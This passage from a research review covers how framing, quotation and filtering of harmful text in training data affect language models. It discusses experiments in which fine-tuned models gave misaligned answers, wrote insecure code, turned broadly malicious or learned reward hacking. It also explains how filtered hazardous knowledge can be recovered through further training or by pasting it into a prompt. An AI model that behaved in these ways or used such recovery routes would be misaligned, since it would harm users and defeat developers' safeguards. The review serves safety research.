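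The rate of misaligned answers was about 30 percentage points higher with demonstrations of financial advice and 32 points higher with demonstrations of sports advice. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. Labelling the financial questions and answers as negative examples also prevented the effect. But when the researchers told the model to continue in the style of the financial documents, 68% of its answers were misaligned. Harmless documents with a similar instruction had no such effect, so the effect required both harmful content and a cue to imitate it.

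The pattern also appeared in Grok 4.1, but GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between demonstrations and documents. For the models that showed a difference, the experiment confirms that a finished model can use a label when it reads one. Slocum and colleagues found much the same when they asked models about their disclaimers. But a model that understands a label in a prompt may still learn the labelled content when a developer trains it on the same text.

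### Does framing limit how far the harm spreads?

These experiments could mean that framing limits how broadly a model generalises from harmful text but does not stop it from learning the content. The inoculated coding models fit this reading well, since they still wrote insecure code but were mostly not malicious elsewhere. The results for Enkhbayar's warnings and for the disclaimers on false claims are also consistent with models learning the content despite the framing, but neither experiment tested how broadly the models generalised.

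Framing can sometimes suppress the content too. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish." Without the prompt, the trained model answered new questions in English, often still in capitals, so the inoculation suppressed the trait named in the prompt but left much of the other. This may explain why a prompt about being evil reduced malice but not coding errors. It also fits the results from the quarantine documents, which described harmful conduct in detail and reduced both risky advice and broader misalignment in the 120-billion-parameter model.

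The first half of the reading also needs to be qualified, because a classroom message or the word "quarantine" could bring the broader misbehaviour back. It seems more accurate to say that framing can affect *when* a model uses what it has learned. That would be a good result for much harmful speech. A developer might be happy for a model to quote Connolly's post to a law student who asks about the case, as long as it does not write similar posts for anyone else. It is much less reassuring for bomb-making instructions, because a user who wants them can pretend to be a student.

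### How much applies to pretraining

Most of this evidence comes from fine-tuning or later stages of training, as the table shows.

| Study | Models | Where the framing was tested | Framed material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enkhbayar | Llama, 3 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | Insecure code |
| Slocum and colleagues | Llama, 70 billion | Fine-tuning | False claims |
| Tan and colleagues | Mainly GPT-4.1 | Fine-tuning | Insecure code, cheating, unusual tastes |
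| Dubiński and colleagues | Mainly GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Fine-tuning | Insecure code, a Hitler persona, obvious lies |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama, 70 billion | Fine-tuning on documents, then reinforcement learning | Reward hacking |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Nemotron, 30 to 550 billion | Midtraining, then fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | Risky advice and other AI misbehaviour |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | 6.9 billion | Pretraining and midtraining | Accounts of AI behaviour |
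| Liu and colleagues | Mainly Gemini 3.1 Pro | Prompt only | Reckless advice |

Fine-tuning starts with a model that already understands warnings and, in most of these studies, already behaves as an assistant. A short run of similar examples then changes that behaviour. A model at the start of pretraining cannot understand a warning. Later in pretraining, it may see the same slur in abuse, news reports, court judgments and rebuttals, which gives it far more opportunity than fine-tuning does to learn how people use the word in each setting. Framing might therefore work better in pretraining than these experiments suggest. It might also work worse, because inoculation relies on a model's existing understanding of the prompt.

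The results are also hard to apply because none of these studies trained models on news reports, judgments or testimony that quote hateful speech. A direct test would pretrain four models. Three would see the same hateful statements, one as ordinary posts, one as quotations in neutral reports and one inside explicit rebuttals, while the fourth would see none of them. Researchers would need to measure whether each model recognises the statements as hateful, repeats them unprompted, endorses them or becomes hostile in other ways, because a filter that prevents one of these outcomes may not prevent another.

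## Whether the legal and platform tests carry over to training data

Developers who want to keep discussion of harm have to choose their criteria without knowing how much framing matters in pretraining, because nobody has run the experiment that would show it. They could use the criteria that courts and platforms already have, though these were designed for publishing rather than training.

### Eight factors from courts and platforms

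| Factor | Can a filter read it from the page? | Does it matter for training? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Often, but anyone can write one | Only as part of the text the model reads |
| Distance from the quoted view | Usually, if the surrounding text survives | Probably, though direct evidence is thin |
| Speaker | Sometimes, from a byline or web address | Mainly as a clue to the page's stance |
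| Audience | Rarely | No, but the model's users matter |
| Reach | Rarely | No, but the number of copies in the corpus matters |
| Likely effect | No | Yes, as an effect on the model |
| Treatment of doubt | Not a property of the page | Yes |
| Right of appeal | Not a property of the page | Yes, for kinds of writing more than single pages |

Purpose is hard to carry over to training data because most purpose exceptions protect an act, such as a journalist's possession of a bomb manual. When a developer trains a model, the act is the training, and it has the same purpose for every page in the corpus. A researcher's good reasons for posting a manual don't justify training on that copy while discarding an identical one posted by a terrorist. Germany's clause fits better because it can protect "the material" as well as the act. A model can learn from a documentary's explanation of a Nazi flag,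 whereas a museum's reasons for hanging one don't affect what it learns.

The test of whether a writer rejects the quoted view carries over better, because the disapproval is often in the text. But it can be lost when the data is collected and prepared. Software that extracts text from a web page may drop a headline or the formatting of a quotation, and a crawler may save a reply without the post it answers. Long documents are also split into pieces for training. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, the study of filtering out knowledge related to biological weapons, processed 2,048 tokens at a time. A long court judgment would be split, perhaps with a quoted threat in one piece and the judge's condemnation in another. Many newer models train on longer passages, so such splits are less common.

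A byline or web address can identify the speaker and give a useful clue to stance, since courts, for example, rarely publish propaganda. Developers who license newspaper archives already rely on this information about the source. Relying on it disadvantages people without an institutional affiliation, including most survivors. Some facts about speakers, such as who funded Roj TV, never appear on the page.

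Audience and reach have counterparts in training. The audience that matters is the people who will use the model, not the original audience, such as Jersild's well-informed viewers. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to modify therefore has more reason to worry about its training text than one that controls access. For reach, the number of times a post's words appear in the corpus matters more than the number of people who saw the post. Removing duplicate pages does not remove a sentence that 200 different news stories quote. Most copies of a notorious threat may therefore be in journalism, and a filter that removed only the original post would leave almost every copy in place.

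Developers care most about a text's likely effect, which is also the hardest thing to judge from a single page. One page in billions rarely changes a model measurably. But developers can train small models with and without a kind of text and compare them, which courts can't do.

Criminal courts resolve doubt in favour of the accused because a wrongful conviction does grave harm to one person. A filter that wrongly discards a news report punishes nobody, and the report stays online. The damage comes from discarding a large share of one kind of writing. For harmful speech, this seems a good reason to keep doubtful pages, because a few extra hateful ones probably make little difference to a model that has already seen many. For weapon instructions, the filter may have to discard doubtful pages instead. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from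 a small number of examples that the filter misses.

An individual right of appeal would achieve little, because writers do not find out that a filter has removed their pages, and restoring one page would hardly affect the model. It makes more sense to let outsiders challenge how a filter treats a whole kind of writing, which they can do only if developers publish their rules and samples of what they removed. *Deep Ignorance* includes such samples, but its team withheld the full set of removed documents as a precaution. Other developers who filter for dangerous knowledge will probably do the same.

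### Eight documents under five rules

Applying the rules to the same documents makes their differences easier to see. Suppose a neo-Nazi's post contains an ethnic slur, a banned Nazi slogan and a call to burn down a hostel. A newspaper quotes the post in full without comment, and a court quotes it while convicting the author. A survivor of the fire describes the attack in detail and repeats what the attackers shouted. A satirist writes a straight-faced recruitment advert for the group that includes the slur and the slogan. Another user replies to the post that calling people by that slur is disgusting, and spells out the slur.

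Two more pages contain no slurs. One, from a drug charity, tells people who intend to take a pill how to test it and what dose is dangerous. The other is a news article that condemns a bomb plot but reproduces the plotter's instructions in enough detail for a reader to follow them.

The table shows the most likely result of applying each rule as written, though a real classifier could misapply any of them. Under the *Safety Pretraining* rubric, a program rewrites a page for a child audience if it scores 1 to 3 and turns it into a refusal if it scores 4 or 5.

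| Document | C4 word list | *Safety Pretraining* score | Safe, topical or toxic | Meta's quotation rule | German obvious-opposition standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neo-Nazi post | Removed | 5 | Toxic | Removed | Fails |
| News report | Removed | 4 or 5 | Topical | Allowed | Fails |
| Judgment | Removed | 4 or 5 | Topical | Allowed | Passes |
| Survivor's testimony | Removed | 4 or 5 | Topical | Allowed | Passes |
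| Satire | Removed | 4 or 5 | Unclear | May be removed | Fails unless the mockery is obvious |
| Reply quoting the slur | Removed | 3 or 4 | Topical | Allowed | Not covered |
| Drug safety page | Kept | 4 | Unclear | Not covered | Not covered |
| Article with bomb instructions | Kept | 5 | Unclear | Not covered | Not covered |

All five rules reject the neo-Nazi post, but they give different results for every other text. The word list removes every page with the slur. Even if the news report masked the slur with asterisks, the list might still remove it, because Shutterstock's list also includes "swastika", which a reporter might need to describe graffiti on the hostel. The list also includes "rape", so it removes testimony about sexual violence that uses the word.

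The rubric gives similar results for a different reason. Both the news report and the judgment contain a violent threat. The reply might score only a 3, because the criterion for a 4 mentions slurs "directed at individuals or groups" and the reply doesn't direct the slur at anyone. If the judgment gets a high score, the refusal dialogue that replaces it will probably leave out the court's reasoning about why the post was a crime.

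Meta's rule would allow a neutral news report that clearly reports the post without opposing it, but the German standard would not, because it requires obvious opposition. In a real German case, the newspaper would rely on the statute's separate exception for reporting. A developer who adopted the German standard without that exception would therefore remove neutral news reports from the training data.

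The same standard makes more sense for satire. If nothing in the text reveals the joke, a model learns much the same thing from a satirical advert as from a sincere one. Convicting a satirist because some readers missed the joke seems harsh, but a filter could reasonably discard such pages without implying that their authors did anything wrong.

Mendu and colleagues' definitions do not settle whether the drug safety page is topical or toxic. They class "addiction rehabilitation resources" as topical and "instructional content for substance abuse" as toxic, and advice on taking a pill more safely has something in common with both. The rubric is stricter and gives a 4 to detailed medical advice that could lead to harm. Filtering with the word list keeps the page unless the page mentions sex.

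Only the rubric clearly catches the bomb instructions in the article, even though it does worst at preserving journalism. A classifier that judges intent might well label the article topical, because it is a news story that condemns a plot. Meta's quotation rule and the German standard are about hateful speech and Nazi symbols, so they do not apply, although other rules would.

### A condemned recipe still works

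Condemning a set of instructions does not make them less useful, a point reflected in British terrorism law. There is also evidence that models learn from short passages inside documents about something else. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from English pages, some of which contained a few words of French. A model might learn a bomb recipe from a disapproving article in the same way.

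The filter in *Deep Ignorance* accordingly removes documents regardless of their stance. The team extracted 6,178 technical terms from papers on hazardous biology, and its strong filter discarded every document containing at least two of them. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training, or about 35 million, and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used a classifier to review the documents flagged in the final stage, and removed 4.96% of all documents in that stage.

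The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and tested them on questions about harmless biology that is closely related to weapons. Guessing would score 25% on these questions.

| Filter | Hazard questions, all options shown | Hazard questions, options scored separately | General knowledge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weaker | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

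The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood.

The effect on nearby knowledge is less certain. The team found only minor effects on its general benchmarks, which included school and college biology. But it excluded virology and medical genomics from that check because they overlap with the hazard questions, so it did not measure any loss of the harmless knowledge closest to the target.

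The samples of removed documents include a review of possible causes of Crohn's disease, a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave of Covid, and an encyclopedia entry about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. The weaker filter removed all three, even though its classifier could have kept them. The team says that its filters probably have high false-positive rates and often removed non-technical writing about Covid. With a less sensitive setting, the classifier removed only 0.94% of the documents in the main stage. If that setting was closer to the truth, about eight in nine of the documents removed by the strong filter had little to do with the hazard. Science and common-sense benchmarks would hardly show the loss of writing about how the pandemic affected people's lives.

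Companies have run similar filters. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the level of random guessing, and the model kept its beneficial abilities. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said it had filtered the training data of an open model for "hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told the magazine that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work.

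### Why knowledge and hostility respond differently

These results seem to conflict with the experiments in which removing toxic text left models less safe or worse at recognising abuse. *Deep Ignorance* tested some of the *Safety Pretraining* models and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to corrupt through further training. The paper suggests that filtering works on precise knowledge found in only a small set of documents, but not on tendencies such as toxicity, which require no particular facts. This is a hypothesis, although *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

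Rathi and Radford offer a related explanation, based on models they trained to refuse medical questions. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. It only had to recognise an unfamiliar subject. A model trained without abuse has a harder task, because it has still seen most of the same words in harmless settings and has to judge whether someone is using or mentioning them. It can hardly learn that distinction from a corpus that contains only one side.

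If this is right, developers should consider stance when they filter speech but not when they filter instructions. A passage that condemns a slur may teach a model how people respond to slurs, but harmful instructions are no safer for a model to learn when the text around them condemns their use.

### Keeping the article and removing the recipe

For technical subjects, the level of detail is a better dividing line than the author's attitude. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for biological risk, sorts knowledge into three tiers:

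- a very small set of the most dangerous topics, which developers should exclude from training data
- research with notable potential for misuse, which vetted scientists could reach through restricted models
- related biology, including general or commonly known facts about risky topics, which a model should never refuse to discuss.

A history of germ warfare would mostly fall into the third tier, even if its author admired the programme.

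Token filtering could apply this line within a page, so a developer could skip the instructions in the article about the bomb plot and train on the rest. Rathi and Radford's medical experiment gives some idea of the side effects. Their filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one told a user that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. The models lost a little knowledge of biology and nothing measurable in other sciences or the humanities. But medicine has a recognisable vocabulary, and the researchers concede that filtering is hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses.

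The 2026 paper *Mark, Don't Erase* takes the opposite approach and keeps the hazardous knowledge in the model. It puts a special marker before hazardous sentences during further pretraining, because dangerous and harmless science share too many words and concepts to separate cleanly. The resulting model withholds hazardous answers and refuses far fewer questions about related subjects than a model with ordinary refusal training. As with other labels, someone could still recover the hazardous knowledge.

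A purpose exception may be more useful at a later stage, when a developer decides who can use a model. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered version and trusted users a complete one. They found that a developer could add the missing material back fairly efficiently. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes another method, which confines dangerous knowledge to a removable part of the model so that one training run produces both versions. The developer can then take into account a biologist's reasons for wanting dangerous information, much as an academic's reasons count under British terrorism law. Anthropic, which is developing a method of this kind, warns that some abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate.

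Filtering also doesn't prevent a model from using harmful text that a user supplies. The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models answered hazard questions well when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Someone who has found the bomb article could likewise paste it into a prompt. O'Brien, the study's lead author, has warned that companies may be treating filtering as a robust solution for openly released models when it is insufficient by itself.

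### Official rules on training data

China regulates what developers may collect. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, from February 2024, required developers to assess each source before collecting from it and to reject it if more than 5% of its content was "illegal and unhealthy information". The draft national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, kept the 5% limit. The final version, Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and is a recommended standard, as its number, GB/T 45654—2025, indicates. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warns in its English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, that the stricter measures may be hard to enforce while Chinese companies are competing so fiercely.

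The 5% clause makes no exception for reporting, research or condemnation. According to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, "illegal and unhealthy" covers 11 illegal and nine undesirable types of information, ranging from opposing the basic principles of the constitution to using exaggerated headlines. An assessor who counted quotations toward the 5% could reject an entire archive that documents extremist propaganda, including its commentary, but accept a forum where 4% of the posts are hateful.

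*Position* points out that anyone who filters or manipulates public data can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. If a company published a corpus built under these rules, developers in other countries who trained on it would inherit its omissions.

The European Union concentrates on disclosure. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for that summary, published in July 2025, calls for a general description of how the developer avoided or removed illegal content, and gives keywords and classifiers as examples. It does not call for figures on how much the filters removed or how often they were wrong.

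The EU's voluntary code of practice, also from July 2025, includes a form for developers to document how they detect unsuitable data sources, including those with illegal content. For the most advanced models, the code lists filtering training data as one possible safeguard.

The two EU documents do not exempt discussion of harm, but they do not require developers to remove it either. What counts as "illegal" depends on other laws, including their exceptions. A German newspaper can lawfully print a Nazi slogan in a report on a trial, so the report is not illegal content. A developer whose filter discards the report anyway breaks no rule, and the template includes no question about the loss.
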